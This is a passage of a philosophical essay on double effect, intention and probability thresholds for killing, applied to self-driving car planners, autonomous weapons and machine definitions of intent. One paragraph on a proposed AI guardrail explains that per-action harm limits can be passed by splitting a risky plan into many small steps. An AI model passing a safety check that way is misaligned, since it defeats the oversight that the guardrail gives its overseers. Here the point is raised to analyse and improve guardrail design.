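A high probability doesn't turn a side effect into an aim, either. The tactical bomber is certain that the children will die, but their deaths don't help the raid succeed. If thicker fog raised the drive's chance of killing Jones to 50%, his death still wouldn't help the passenger, but the drive would be indefensible. It would fail the fourth condition because the harm would be out of proportion to the good.

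In the doctrine, probability properly bears on proportionality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Catholic tradition judges whether a bad effect is proportionate partly by how certain it is. The size of the benefit also matters. The Anscombe Bioethics Centre points out that a small risk of death may be acceptable when the aim is to save many lives, but is far less acceptable when the aim is to sell an acne medicine.

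Lowering the probability of harm helps the driver's case much more than the assassin's. If the fog thins and the risk to Jones falls to 0.1%, the passenger gains as much as before, so the expected benefit rises from 5 to 50 times the expected harm. But when a plan works only through a harm, making the harm less likely also makes the good less likely. If the assassin moves back until the shot has a 0.1% chance of killing, the patients' prospects fall in proportion, and the expected benefit remains 5 times the expected harm.

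An act may still be a less serious wrong if it is less likely to kill. *Non-consequentialist principles under conditions of uncertainty* (2023) considers someone who leads an unsuspecting person onto the track in front of a runaway tram, and asks whether it matters that the person has only a small chance of being killed. It argues that we shouldn't expect the seriousness of the wrong to increase linearly with the degree of risk. A shot with a 1% chance of killing Jones need not be only a hundredth as wrong as one that is certain to kill him.

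### Intention and likelihood combined

*Five views on killing the innocent* (Pruss, 2020) lists double effect alongside a rival view called Loose Carefulness, which allows people to act to prevent a worse evil only when the act isn't likely to kill an innocent person. The table applies both views to an example of each combination of intention and likelihood.

| Case | Jones's or the children's deaths | Chance of death | Double effect | Loose Carefulness |
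|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terror bomber | Means | Certain | Wrong, or very hard to justify | Forbidden |
| Assassin's long shot | Means | 1% | Wrong, or very hard to justify | Not forbidden |
| Tactical bomber | Side effect | Certain | Permissible if proportionate | Forbidden |
| Drive through fog | Side effect | 1% | Permissible if proportionate | Not forbidden |

The two views differ on the assassin and the tactical bomber. Loose Carefulness permits the assassin's shot, which is a serious problem for the view. It would also rule out most modern warfare, since, as McMahan observes, fighting a war without harming civilians is virtually impossible.

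The tactical bomber is a weaker example for double effect than philosophers often assume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the usual discussions never mention a duty to warn civilians or move them away, although the customary laws of war require both where feasible. A raid could meet Mangan's four conditions and still be wrong because nobody warned the civilians.

### When the risk is the means

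Some plans require people to be in danger but don't require anyone to be hurt. *Paying People to Risk Life or Limb* (Hughes, 2018) describes a medical researcher who releases a very low dose of a toxin into a town's water supply to see whether it affects disease rates. The researcher may hope to show that the dose is harmless. A factory that pollutes the same water might expose the town to just as much danger, but only as a side effect of making its goods.

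Under Mangan's conditions, the researcher looks much like the factory's managers. Illness is neither the goal nor the means in either case, so whether the act is permissible depends only on proportionality. Hughes objects that the researcher uses the residents by exposing them to the risk. The argument relies on the Kantian principle that it is wrong to treat people merely as a means, which someone does by pursuing a purpose through treatment to which those people couldn't rationally consent. The factory's managers could make their whole plan without thinking about the danger to the town, but the researcher couldn't.

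The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for this kind of view. If intending a risk is suspect, some rescues ought to be suspect too. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a dying patient seems to impose a risk intentionally, since the operation is a way of replacing a high risk of death with a lower one. So does a parent who throws a child from a burning building.

Hughes (2020), in *Risk, Double Effect, and the Social Benefit Requirement*, answers that the danger of surgery does nothing to improve the patient's health. This seems right, because a perfectly safe operation would suit the surgeon even better. But if everyone already knew that the toxin was safe, the researcher would have nothing to study. The researcher needs residents to drink something that, as far as anyone knows, might make them ill, so the risk itself, in the subjective sense of probability,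 is part of the means.

So an agent can use people by exposing them to a risk, even if the plan would work without any harm. Quinn's explanation fits the case well, since the researcher presumes that the town is available for the experiment. His definition doesn't quite fit, because it covers only agency in which somebody is harmed, and the residents may all stay healthy.

Unlike the assassin's plan, the researcher's study can succeed without anybody falling ill, so a lower chance of illness reduces the expected harm without necessarily reducing the benefit. Using people in this way therefore becomes easier to justify as the risk falls, though it still needs more justification than the factory's pollution. Hughes accepts safety trials on healthy volunteers only where the prospect of social benefit is great, and thinks researchers should normally design them to avoid a significant risk of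 death or lasting injury.

The same distinction applies to road tests. A company that sends a prototype through a crowded street to learn how often it brakes too late for pedestrians makes those pedestrians part of the experiment. They wouldn't be part of an experiment if the company sent the same car to collect a passenger, although they might be in just as much danger.

### Does a bad intention make the act wrong?

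McMahan wrote in 2009 that critics had probably reduced double effect to a minority position among moral philosophers. The doctrine has kept more of its intuitive appeal than its philosophical support, and *Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect* cites empirical studies in which many people's judgements fit it.

Judith Jarvis Thomson objects that the doctrine makes permissibility depend on the wrong thing. Suppose a pilot asks whether it is permissible to bomb the facility beside the hospital. It would be very odd to answer that this depends on the pilot's intention. Thomson thinks the reasons for and against the raid are facts about the world, such as what it would achieve and who would die. A bad intention may show that the pilot is a bad person, but whether the pilot may drop the bombs is a separate question.

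T. M. Scanlon develops this objection in his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*. A moral principle can guide someone deciding what to do, or it can help us criticise how someone decided. Intention matters when we criticise, because it shows which considerations the person took to be good reasons. But the act is wrong because those considerations didn't justify it. Terror bombing is impermissible because frightening civilians isn't a military objective that can justify killing them. Scanlon could presumably condemn the assassin in the same way, since other people's need for Jones's organs doesn't justify shooting at Jones.

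McMahan replies that believers in double effect don't expect people to inspect their own intentions. Conscientious people usually settle whether an act is permissible before they form the intention to do it. A terror bomber already has a reason for dropping the bombs and can sensibly ask whether it is permissible to drop them for that reason.

Scanlon also argues that permissibility concerns what an agent can choose, and that nobody can simply choose to find a reason convincing. McMahan thinks this argument would rule out duties that people do have. Someone who could save a stranger with almost no sacrifice might be indifferent to the stranger's need, which is the only reason to help. If people had duties only where they could choose to find the reason for acting convincing, this person would have no duty to save the stranger.

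In Frances Kamm's version of the objection, a bomber's bad reasons don't affect the victims, so they have no right that the bomber act for better ones. McMahan answers that the same argument would also count against the distinction between killing and letting die. In his example, an enemy is about to murder a man, and a bystander isn't required to prevent it because doing so would mean suffering several broken bones. Instead, the bystander shoots the man before the enemy can, to preserve his organs for transplant, and is injured just as badly in the process. The man would have died anyway, but most people think he had a right not to be killed by the bystander.

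This is a good reply to critics who accept the distinction between killing and letting die, as Thomson and Kamm do. It doesn't directly show that intention matters, and someone who rejects both distinctions can ignore it.

The uncle in the storm is a harder case than the assassin, because the two requests are outwardly identical and keeping a car dry seems a good enough reason to impose a one-in-a-million risk. On Scanlon's view, the heir's request is probably permissible, though it reveals an appalling character. McMahan thinks the intention transforms the morality of the act itself. Hughes (2020) offers a version of double effect that accommodates both views. An agent whose reasoning involves intending harm acts unethically unless there is some special justification. The action itself is impermissible if the only plausible reasons for doing it involve intending harm and no special justification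 is available. The heir therefore acts unethically, but this test does not rule out the request, because there is a plausible innocent reason to ask somebody to close a car's windows.

### When the aims are obscure

Engineers may know a lot about how often a car endangers cyclists but little about what, if anything, its software aims at. If Thomson and Scanlon are right, the engineers can still judge whether a manoeuvre is permissible. To do so, they need to know how much danger it creates and what could justify that danger.

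Believers in double effect can also make some progress without knowing the system's aims. Hughes's test involves identifying plausible reasons for an action, which outsiders can often do. Suppose a car regularly moves towards cyclists without saving time or making anyone safer or more comfortable. People can object without finding a hostile intention in the software, because a risk that does no good can't be proportionate.

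Inferring people's aims from bad results is unreliable. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who diverts a runaway tram onto a worker to spare a rare wildflower. Many people may be inclined to say that this person intended the worker's death, even though the death is no more useful for saving the flower than it would be for saving five people in the flower's place.

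McMahan describes a military commander who faces a similar choice with better information. One pilot has good motives but would probably miss the facility. The other is highly skilled but wants to kill the children in the hospital. McMahan thinks the commander may send the skilled pilot, because commanders are mainly responsible for what their subordinates do, while the subordinates are responsible for their own motives. By the same reasoning, a company could deploy a car whose aims it doesn't understand if the car drives safely enough.

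But the commander knows what the pilot will do on this raid. If the enemy evacuated the hospital the night before, the tactical bomber would fly as planned, while the terror bomber would want another target. Until then, their records might be identical. Likewise, a car's measured risk describes the conditions under which it was measured, and the car's aims, if it has any, affect what it does when those conditions change. Engineers can test for some of this by giving the car a safer path that is otherwise just as good. If harm to the cyclist is only a side effect of the car's aims, nothing in those aims favors the riskier path.

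## Can a prohibition on killing be stated in probabilities?

In its traditional Catholic form, double effect forbids intentionally killing an innocent person, whatever the benefits. Anyone who applies that rule has to know who is innocent. Michael Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, describe a skier who is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, who may be trying to kill them or may know nothing about the avalanche. On some moral theories, shooting a would-be murderer is a duty, but shooting someone who endangers others innocently is always wrong. The shooter can't find out whether the skier is innocent, and knows only how probable it is.

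The harm in this section is nearly always a death, so "risk" means probability alone, except when it refers to the Munich planner's figures.

### Any chance, certainty, or a limit

Absolutists hold that some acts are wrong however much good they would do. They could forbid the shot if there is any chance that the skier is innocent. But there is always some chance, so this rule leads to the paralysis problem. They could forbid it only if the skier is certainly innocent, but then the prohibition would almost never apply. The remaining option is to set a probability of innocence above which nobody may shoot, whatever the benefits, and below which a good enough result can justify the shot.

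Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, prefers the example of a criminal court, because many absolutists would allow shooting even an innocent skier, while hardly anyone defends punishing people for crimes they didn't commit. A court can never be certain of guilt, so it must either convict no one or eventually punish an innocent person.

Absolutists can't avoid probabilities by forbidding only intentional killing. That would settle the case of most drivers, who can be fairly sure that they don't intend to kill anybody, but not the case of the skier, where the shooter intends to kill and is unsure only whether the victim is innocent. The shooter might say that killing an innocent person was never part of the plan, but Huemer imagines a terror bomber who offers the same defence. The bomber didn't care whether the people in the city were civilians, and the plan would have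 worked just as well if they had all been soldiers. If defenders of double effect accepted this excuse, they would have to acquit their standard example of a wrongdoer. They therefore have to say that the prohibition also covers intentionally killing people while having good reason to believe they are innocent, and how good that reason must be is again a question about probability.

### Permitted risks that add up

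Any particular threshold looks arbitrary. If a 0.1% chance of killing an innocent person is acceptable, it is hard to explain why 0.2% isn't. Combining acts causes a more serious problem. With a limit of 1%, two acts that each carry a 0.6% chance of killing an innocent person are both allowed if they do enough good. If the risks are independent, doing both carries about a 1.2% chance (1 − 0.994²) of killing at least one innocent person, which is over the limit.

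The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* presents Smith and Jackson's version, in which a second skier on another path threatens ten other people. If each skier has an independent probability *p* of being innocent, the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

$$1-(1-p)^2 = 2p-p^2$$

With a limit of 10% and *p* at 8%, the combined chance is about 15%, so the shooter may kill either skier but not both. Judging each shot separately would permit killing both with two shots, but it would still forbid a very good marksman from killing both with one bullet, because that single act would be over the limit. It is hard to believe that the number of bullets determines whether killing both is permissible.

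Some pairs of acts are fine separately and wrong together. Huemer describes a bomb that anyone can defuse by cutting either of two wires, but that explodes if somebody cuts both. Cutting one wire changes the effect of cutting the other. Unlike the bomb case, the skier case is a problem for thresholds, because shooting one skier doesn't change anything about the other.

For a machine that repeats similar acts, the numbers grow quickly. With a limit of one in a million per manoeuvre, the chance of at least one death over a million independent manoeuvres at the limit is

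$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{10^6}\approx 63\%$$

Engineers also have to decide where one manoeuvre ends and the next begins, because a limit "per manoeuvre" means little without that definition. The Munich planner selects a path ten times a second, so it makes a million selections in about 28 hours of driving, although those selections aren't independent.

Applying the limit to the running total of risk would forbid even a very cautious court system. Huemer considers one that convicts only when the probability of innocence is below a thousandth of the limit. If the limit is 1%, that means fewer than one mistake in 100,000 convictions, which is far more cautious than any real court. Yet a million convictions at that standard would still be almost certain to include an innocent person. If each juror had a separate total instead, someone who had once helped to convict a defendant with a 4% chance of innocence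 would need stronger evidence at the next trial than a juror who had not. Similarly, a self-driving car with a lifetime limit would have to drive more and more cautiously, and eventually stop, because of the risk from past journeys, even though they had ended safely.

### A separate limit for each person

In 2008, Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Smith and Jackson that the limit should apply to each potential victim separately. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, their view considers the chance of violating each skier's rights on its own. If that chance is 8% for each, the presence of one skier does not strengthen any complaint the other has, so the shooter may kill both, with one bullet or two. The reply fits the idea that a prohibition on killing protects individuals. It also allows courts to punish, since each defendant faces only a small chance of wrongful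 punishment.

A limit on the risk of each action does not cap the total risk to a person who is exposed repeatedly. Suppose the limit is a 3 in 100,000 chance of serious injury, and 20 automated cars pass a cyclist at exactly that risk on each of 250 working days. No single pass breaks the rule, but the cyclist's chance of a serious injury during the year is about 14%.

Huemer's main objection is that a limit on the risk to each person permits large harms if the risk is spread over many people. For example, a soldier in a just war can end it in one of three ways, each of which would save far more lives than it took. The soldier can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being a civilian. The soldier can bomb a building with 500 people inside, with a 10% chance that they are all civilians and a 90% chance that they are all combatants. Or the soldier can have a computer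 pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing its million civilians. A limit of 10% per person forbids shooting the brother but permits destroying the city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities had only a 10% chance of dying.

The Munich planner limits the risk to each person separately. With a limit of 3 in 100,000, it would reject a path that imposes a risk of 3.1 in 100,000 on a single pedestrian. If the only other path imposed 2.9 in 100,000 on each of 50 people outside a stadium, the planner would take that path, although its total risk would be 145 in 100,000. The part of the score that favours low average risk can't prevent this, because the planner compares only paths that meet the limit. A second limit on the total risk of each path would prevent it.

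Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, gives another reason to doubt that each person's own probability of being killed is what counts. Allie, a demolition worker, hears a voice inside a building, which makes it 80% likely that somebody is there. She blows up the building anyway and kills Bruce. If ten people had been equally likely to be the one inside, the chance of killing Bruce in particular would have been only 8%, but Allie would seem to wrong him just as much. Lazar is inclined to count the risk of killing any innocent person, but hasn't reached a settled view.

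### A threshold from stochastic dominance

In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney tries to show that a threshold needn't be arbitrary. The argument uses stochastic dominance, a way of comparing uncertain options without multiplying probabilities by values. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of goodness, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. Suppose two tickets depend on the same toss of a fair coin, and one pays $1 on heads while the other pays $2 on tails. The heads ticket does better if the coin lands heads, but the tails ticket is dominant, because both have a 50% chance of paying at least $1 and only the tails ticket can pay $2. Someone who simply prefers more money to less has no reason to choose the heads ticket.

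Tarsney then imagines someone who has a ticket to a big game but may have promised to help a friend, Petunia, paint her house that afternoon. For an absolutist about promises, keeping one is better than any amount of fun, and breaking one is worse than any amount of boredom. If there was no promise, the game is more enjoyable than painting. If *p* is the probability that the promise was made, the options compare as follows.

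| Chance of a result at least as good as | Painting | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a promise | 1 | 1 |
| Painting when there was no promise | 1 | 1 − *p* |
| Seeing the game when there was no promise | *p* | 1 − *p* |
| Keeping a promise | *p* | 0 |

Painting is at least as likely as the game to reach each level once *p* is at least 1 − *p*, that is, at least 0.5. If the promise is more likely than that, going to the game is irrational by the absolutist's own standards. The threshold falls to 0.4 if there is a one-in-three chance that the team will lose and spoil the afternoon, because the game's chance of giving the best result short of a kept promise is then two-thirds of 1 − *p*.

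The argument also avoids a problem for absolutists who treat a violation as infinitely bad. Multiplying an infinite loss by any nonzero probability gives an infinite loss, so a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking a promise would be as bad as certainly breaking it. Stochastic dominance doesn't imply this, because it only compares probabilities.

A threshold of 50% is much too permissive for killing, though. Stochastic dominance would not rule out punishing a defendant who had a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney treats the result as a minimum, to which absolutists can add stricter principles, and says that the threshold can fall close to zero when people are also uncertain about how good their options are in other ways. But in the simple cases, where it is clearest, the argument sets the same limit for killing as for telling a white lie.

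For combined acts, Tarsney proposes judging each choice separately and counting choices by what the agent can control independently. A marksman who could shoot the two skiers one at a time faces two choices, even if he shoots both with a single bullet. If he can only shoot both or neither, he faces one choice, and the combined risk counts. Tarsney admits this is very counterintuitive, since the same bullet kills the same people in both situations.

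Tarsney accepts it because of a chain of cases. If somebody may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others, then surely a thousand people may each do so once. One person may then do it a thousand times, and may do it all at once by pressing a thousand buttons. So that person may also press a master button that has the same effect as the thousand. Small changes then lead to a case in which the master button is the only button, then one in which exactly ten innocent people are certain to die, and finally one in which their names are known. An absolutist has to reject one of these steps, and Tarsney thinks the least bad one to reject is the step that removes the separate buttons.

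Designers of self-driving cars can do little except set rules that cover many manoeuvres at once. Suppose a rule allows a million manoeuvres, each with the maximum permitted risk of death, an independent one in a million. Choosing that rule then carries a 63% chance of at least one death, which exceeds even a 50% threshold, although the risk of each manoeuvre is far below it.

### A weight instead of a threshold

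*In dubious battle* (Lazar 2018) rejects a threshold for killing modelled on the criminal standard of reasonable doubt, and favours fitting duties into decision theory instead. Lazar's *Duty and Doubt* gives a reason to distrust probability cut-offs in general. In its example, a firefighter deciding whether to start a controlled burn may ignore any possibility that is less than 1% likely. The wind might turn and drive the fire towards a town. But "the wind turns" covers many possibilities, one for each speed and direction, and by dividing them finely enough the firefighter could ignore them all. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) observes that absolutist theories can give enough guidance if people ignore very small chances of violating a duty. Lazar's argument is a serious difficulty for that approach unless there is a principled way to divide the possibilities.

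Lazar proposes comparing the moral reasons for and against an act, weighting each by the probability that it applies. This avoids the combination problem. If killing an innocent person has a weight of 1,000 against it, a 0.6% chance of killing one has a weight of 6. An act that carries this risk and does 10 units of good is then permissible, and so are two such acts together, with 20 units of good against 12. The proposal differs from utilitarianism because the weights can give special importance to one's own duties, and people don't always have to choose the option with the highest score, especially when it would require a great sacrifice from them. Lazar adds that artificial agents already rely on decision theory, so they will all be consequentialists unless someone works out a version for duties.

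Tarsney thinks that finite weights give up most of what was distinctive about duties, because a large enough benefit can then justify an act that is certain to kill someone. Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, objects instead to multiplying weights by probabilities. A driver could save days by taking a truck across farmland where children play and can't be seen from the high cab. This is wrong if the truck carries wheat to sell, but may be required if it carries food to a famine and the children are almost certainly elsewhere. Tenenbaum agrees that the risk matters, but thinks it matters by changing what the driver is doing. He thinks multiplying makes sense mainly for people who are trying to produce as much of something as possible, such as investors. This may well describe how conscientious drivers think, but it is less useful to a programmer, who still has to specify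 how likely it must be that children are present before the vehicle counts as doing something different.

Lee-Stronach argues in *Morality, Uncertainty* that absolutists can have consistent rules for risk if they give up fixed limits. One such rule ranks respect for people above doing good, and considers the good only to break ties. This rule is extreme, since the slightest difference in the chance of a violation outweighs any benefit. A more moderate rule caps how much good can count against a wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which saving lives is worth at most 100, however many people are saved, and killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. Killing an innocent person for certain is then never permissible, but a risk of up to 10% of killing one may be if it saves enough people.

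Lee-Stronach defends the ceiling by arguing that the value of good results depends on how people achieve them. If a society secures its happiness by torturing a child, that happiness, however many people share it, does little or nothing to justify the torture.

Because the value of saving lives has a ceiling, whether one rescue is permissible can depend on another. Suppose that saving ten people is worth 50 and saving twenty is worth 67, with the value levelling off towards 100. If a 4% risk of killing somebody subtracts 40, a rescue that saves ten people at that risk scores 10 and is permissible. Two such rescues together score 67 − 80, or −13, and are not. This is consistent, because the second rescue adds only 17 once the first has taken place, but the second ten people could reasonably ask why their lives count for less.

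### When every option is over the limit

Lee-Stronach also shows that a fixed limit gives no guidance when every option exceeds it. If a car can only brake, with a 1% chance of killing someone, or swerve, with a 30% chance, a strict limit of one in a million forbids both and gives no reason to prefer braking. Lee-Stronach calls the missing principle Moral Dominance: in a forced choice between two acts that are otherwise equally good, only the less wrongful one is permissible.

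The Munich planner doesn't have this gap, because when no path is under its limit, it scores the remaining ones on risk alone. The limit is therefore not a strict prohibition, since whether a path is acceptable depends on what else is available. This is probably the right design for a car, because a car moving at 50 km/h has to take some path. But the planner may still violate Moral Dominance if its equality term carries enough weight to cause levelling down.

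AI researchers have proposed similar limits for software agents. In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described a guardrail that would calculate an upper bound on the probability that an action will cause harm, and block the action if the bound was too high. Since nobody knows for certain which account of the world is correct, the guardrail would base the bound on a cautious account that is still plausible given the evidence. Bengio and colleagues later suggested that a separate AI, built to explain and predict events rather than pursue goals, could supply the probabilities.

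A guardrail that checks actions one at a time is exposed to the combination problem. If the limit is 0.1% per action, the guardrail would block a plan with a 1% chance of causing harm in one step, but allow the same plan if it were split into twenty steps of 0.05% each. This can happen even when the agent isn't trying to evade the limit, because long tasks consist of small steps.

Engineers could instead give each task a total risk allowance. The chance that at least one step causes harm is at most the sum of the chances for each step, whether or not the steps are independent. If the sum stays below 0.1%, so does the risk of the whole task, provided that the bounds are correct. Huemer's question about jurors then applies to copies of the agent. Ten thousand copies that each use up an allowance of 0.1% would cause about ten harmful incidents on average, but a shared allowance might stop one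 copy's harmless work because of what the others had done.

Blocking an action is safe only if doing nothing is safe. Doing nothing is usually safe when an agent is about to delete a file, but not when a car is in the middle lane of a motorway. In cases like the car's, a guardrail needs to rank the options that exceed its limit, as the Munich planner does.

### Targets who are only probably combatants

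A weapon that selects its own targets resembles the skier case more than the car does. With a car, it is uncertain whether a collision will happen. A weapon's operators intend it to kill the person it selects, but they don't know whether that person is a combatant or a civilian with a full right not to be killed.

In *Risky Killing*, Lazar argues that this uncertainty affects how seriously a killing wrongs its victim. In his example, Allie hears that a sniper is firing at a rally, and she can stop the shooting only by blowing up the building where Bruce is standing. In one version, a radio report and a look through a telescope make her 99% sure that Bruce is the sniper. In another, she can barely see him and puts the probability at 20%. Bruce is in fact innocent, and in the first version the rifle she thought she saw is a camera with a long lens. Allie violates his right to life in both versions,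 but Lazar thinks she wrongs him more gravely when she is less sure. He argues that she then shows less respect for Bruce's life and makes his survival depend more on luck, because she is ready to kill him on very weak evidence.

Lazar illustrates the effect with admittedly artificial numbers. Killing an innocent person counts as −100 if the killer was certain of the victim's innocence, and rises steadily to −50 if the killer was certain of the victim's guilt. With a probability of innocence *q*, the expected wrong is

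$$q\,(50+50q)$$

This comes to 37.5 for a target with an even chance of being innocent and 85.5 for one who is 90% likely to be innocent. Without the adjustment, the figures would be 50 and 90. An objective worth 40 would therefore justify killing the first target only if Lazar is right.

If either of two targets would serve the purpose, Lazar's view permits an attack only on the one more likely to be a combatant. A weapon that fires at anyone it rates as more than 90% likely to be a combatant doesn't meet this standard, because it treats a 91% target and a 99% target alike. Lazar also thinks the wrong of killing someone increases at a growing rate as they become more likely to be innocent, so his view allows much stronger objections to killing a probable civilian than it would if the wrong increased in simple proportion to that likelihood.

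For Lazar, the relevant probability is the one the killer sincerely and sanely believes. A weapon's software produces a number, but it is doubtful that this expresses respect or disrespect for anybody. The people who chose the 90% setting are more likely to have expressed one or the other. Lazar judges a human killer's act by the risk actually taken, and treats a willingness to take larger risks as a fact about the killer's character. With a weapon, that willingness is a setting that somebody approved, so the approval can be criticized as an act even if the probability has been close to 100% for every target so far.

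The problem of the two skiers also arises here. If the weapon makes 50 independent strikes, each on a target that is 90% likely to be a combatant, there is a 99.5% chance that it will kill at least one civilian. For each strike, Lazar's adjustment makes a mistaken killing little more than half as grave as knowingly killing a civilian. But if we judge the commander's decision to deploy the weapon, and count the risk of killing any innocent person, hardly any of that reduction remains, because a civilian death was almost certain from the start.

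## Can a planner, or its designer, intend harm?

The operators of an autonomous weapon intend it to kill, whatever goes on inside its software. A self-driving car's motion planner is a harder case, because its designers want it to avoid collisions, yet it may pick a path that works only because the car hits somebody. Computer scientists who study machine intention mostly define it by what would have changed the system's choice, which engineers can often find out without settling whether software has a mind.

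### A wall, a verge and a cyclist

A car has lost its brakes and is heading for a wall. On the Munich planner's harm scale, which runs from 0 to 1, hitting the wall would cause the passenger a harm of 0.9. Swerving would instead cause the passenger a harm of 0.2 and a cyclist a harm of 0.5. A planner that minimises total harm swerves, because the total is then 0.7 rather than 0.9.

The same numbers fit two different crashes. In the verge case, soft ground beside the road stops the car, and the cyclist is merely in the way. In the buffer case, the ground is hard and only the impact with the cyclist stops the car. Without the cyclist, the car would run on into another part of the wall. (A real cyclist would barely slow a car down. A small car with somebody in it could, and the reasoning would be the same.)

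*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) proposes a test that separates the two cases. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have chosen the action had the action made no difference to that outcome. We can make the impact independent of the car's choice by supposing either that it never happens or that it happens whichever way the car goes.

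| Total harm | Verge case: swerve / wall | Buffer case: swerve / wall |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 0.7 / 0.9 | 0.7 / 0.9 |
| Impact removed | 0.2 / 0.9 | 0.9 / 0.9 |
| Impact guaranteed | 0.7 / 1.4 | 0.7 / 0.7 |

In the verge case, swerving is better in every row, so hitting the cyclist isn't the reason to swerve. In the buffer case, swerving loses all its advantage once the impact no longer depends on swerving. Double effect treats the impact as a side effect in the verge case and as a means in the buffer case. But a planner that only minimises total harm compares the numbers in the top row, which are the same in both cases, so the distinction doesn't affect what it does.

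The full definition guarantees the outcome instead of removing it. An agent that chooses action *a* intends to affect a set of outcomes *O* if

$$EU(a)\;\le\;\max_{a'}\,EU(a'\ \text{with}\ O\ \text{fixed as it would be under}\ a)$$

and no smaller set will do. *EU* is expected utility, which in the example is total harm with a minus sign, and each *a′* is an alternative action. The definition uses sets because an agent can have several reasons. Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch, and would gain from either death. Guaranteeing Rufus's death wouldn't stop Louis, who would still want Sibella's. Guaranteeing both would, so Louis intends both.

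The result also depends on which alternative we compare the action with. In another of their cases, someone saves George instead of Tom and Jim, because saving Tom and Jim would ruin a new pair of shoes. This person intends only to save George if the alternative is doing nothing, but also intends to spare the shoes if the alternative is saving Tom and Jim. Similarly, a car that squeezes past a cyclist intends to reach its destination if the alternative is not making the trip, but intends to save a few seconds if the alternative is waiting behind the bicycle.

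### The impact and the injury

A less welcome result of the test is that, even in the buffer case, the planner intends to hit the cyclist but doesn't intend the injury. If we treat the impact and the injury as separate outcomes and guarantee only the injury, the penalty for hitting the wall is 0.9 plus 0.5, or 1.4, and swerving is still better. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner get the same result for a runaway tram on a looping track, where one person's body stops the tram before it reaches five others. Whoever diverts the tram intends it to hit that person but doesn't intend the death. If the model uses a single variable for being hit and dying, the agent intends both. They think this simpler model suits an agent who can't imagine one without the other.

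This is the excuse of Bennett's bomber, who needed the civilians only to look dead. It is easier to arrange in software, where a programmer could turn an intended injury into an unintended one by adding a variable to the model, without changing anything the car does. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) goes further, arguing that an agent can intend one outcome without intending another that it knows to be equivalent. That may well be right about how people plan, but for cars, a rule against using the impact seems safer than a rule against intending the injury, because nobody can escape it by changing the model.

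### If the cyclist might get out of the way

So far a swerving car has been certain to hit the cyclist. Suppose instead that the chance is *p*. The expected total harm from swerving is then

$$\text{verge: } 0.2+0.5p \qquad\qquad \text{buffer: } 0.7p+0.9(1-p)=0.9-0.2p$$

When *p* is 100%, the penalty for swerving is 0.7 in both cases. When *p* is 1%, it is 0.205 in the verge case and 0.898 in the buffer case. Both are still below the 0.9 penalty for not swerving, so the planner swerves either way. In the buffer case, it steers at the cyclist for a 1% chance of being stopped.

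The expected harm totals now differ. Anything that helps the cyclist escape lowers the total in the verge case and raises it in the buffer case. Engineers could use this to look for plans that use harm as a means. They would slightly raise a collision probability in the planner's model, work through the consequences, and check whether the score improves.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention still applies when the chance of success is small, because it averages over everything the agent considers possible. They admit that "intends" sounds odd when success is unlikely. "Hopes" fits better for somebody who buys a lottery ticket, or for a surgeon whose operation has a 30% chance of curing the patient. Double effect applies to such hopes as well, since an assassin's shot is wrong even if it has only a 1% chance of killing the target.

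The planner that Geisslinger and colleagues built probably couldn't choose the swerve in the buffer case on the grounds that hitting the cyclist would protect the passenger. In their published formulas, one collision never makes another less likely, so the impact can't count as protection. A planner with a more accurate model of crashes could make that choice, so better physics doesn't necessarily make a planner more ethical.

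### Broader and narrower definitions

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, correct a fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, which requires an intended outcome to be the best one the agent considers possible. Suppose a recommendation algorithm earns a reward whenever a user keeps watching, and earns it most reliably when the user falls asleep with the app on. Under the older definition, the algorithm intends the user to fall asleep with the app on, which it can't influence, but doesn't intend the watching it causes with addictive videos. Ward and colleagues count an outcome as intended only in the circumstances where the agent's choice brings it about, and any chance of success above zero is enough.

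Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts from criminal law and defines intent much more broadly. An agent directly intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that the action might cause it, and aimed at it. An implicit aim is enough, and the agent has one whenever it had an alternative that it expected to be less likely to cause the result. Hitting the wall would spare the cyclist, so under this definition the planner directly intends the impact in the verge case too.

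As written, this clause covers even ordinary overtaking. Waiting behind the bicycle is less likely to end in a collision, so the clause wrongly implies that a car that overtakes with a one-in-100,000 chance of hitting the cyclist directly intends to hit them. Ashton defends the clause as reflecting how courts infer aims from conduct, but accepts that designers must balance it against the car's task, since a very safe car might otherwise never leave the garage.

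Ashton's category of oblique intent is more useful here. It covers side effects that the agent considers almost certain to follow from the action or from its success. Somebody who hides an unreliable bomb on a plane to collect the insurance obliquely intends the passengers' deaths, even if the bomb will probably fail, because the deaths are almost certain if the plan works. By the same reasoning, the planner in the verge case obliquely intends the impact if the cyclist has no time to move, but not if the cyclist will probably get clear. Ashton's companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), adds the category to accounts like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's.

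Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, want to know after a crash whether a car behaved as though it meant to hit somebody. They calculate the highest and lowest probability of a collision that any reasonable way of driving would have produced, and see where the car's own driving falls between them:

$$\rho=\frac{P_{\text{car}}-P_{\min}}{P_{\max}-P_{\min}}$$

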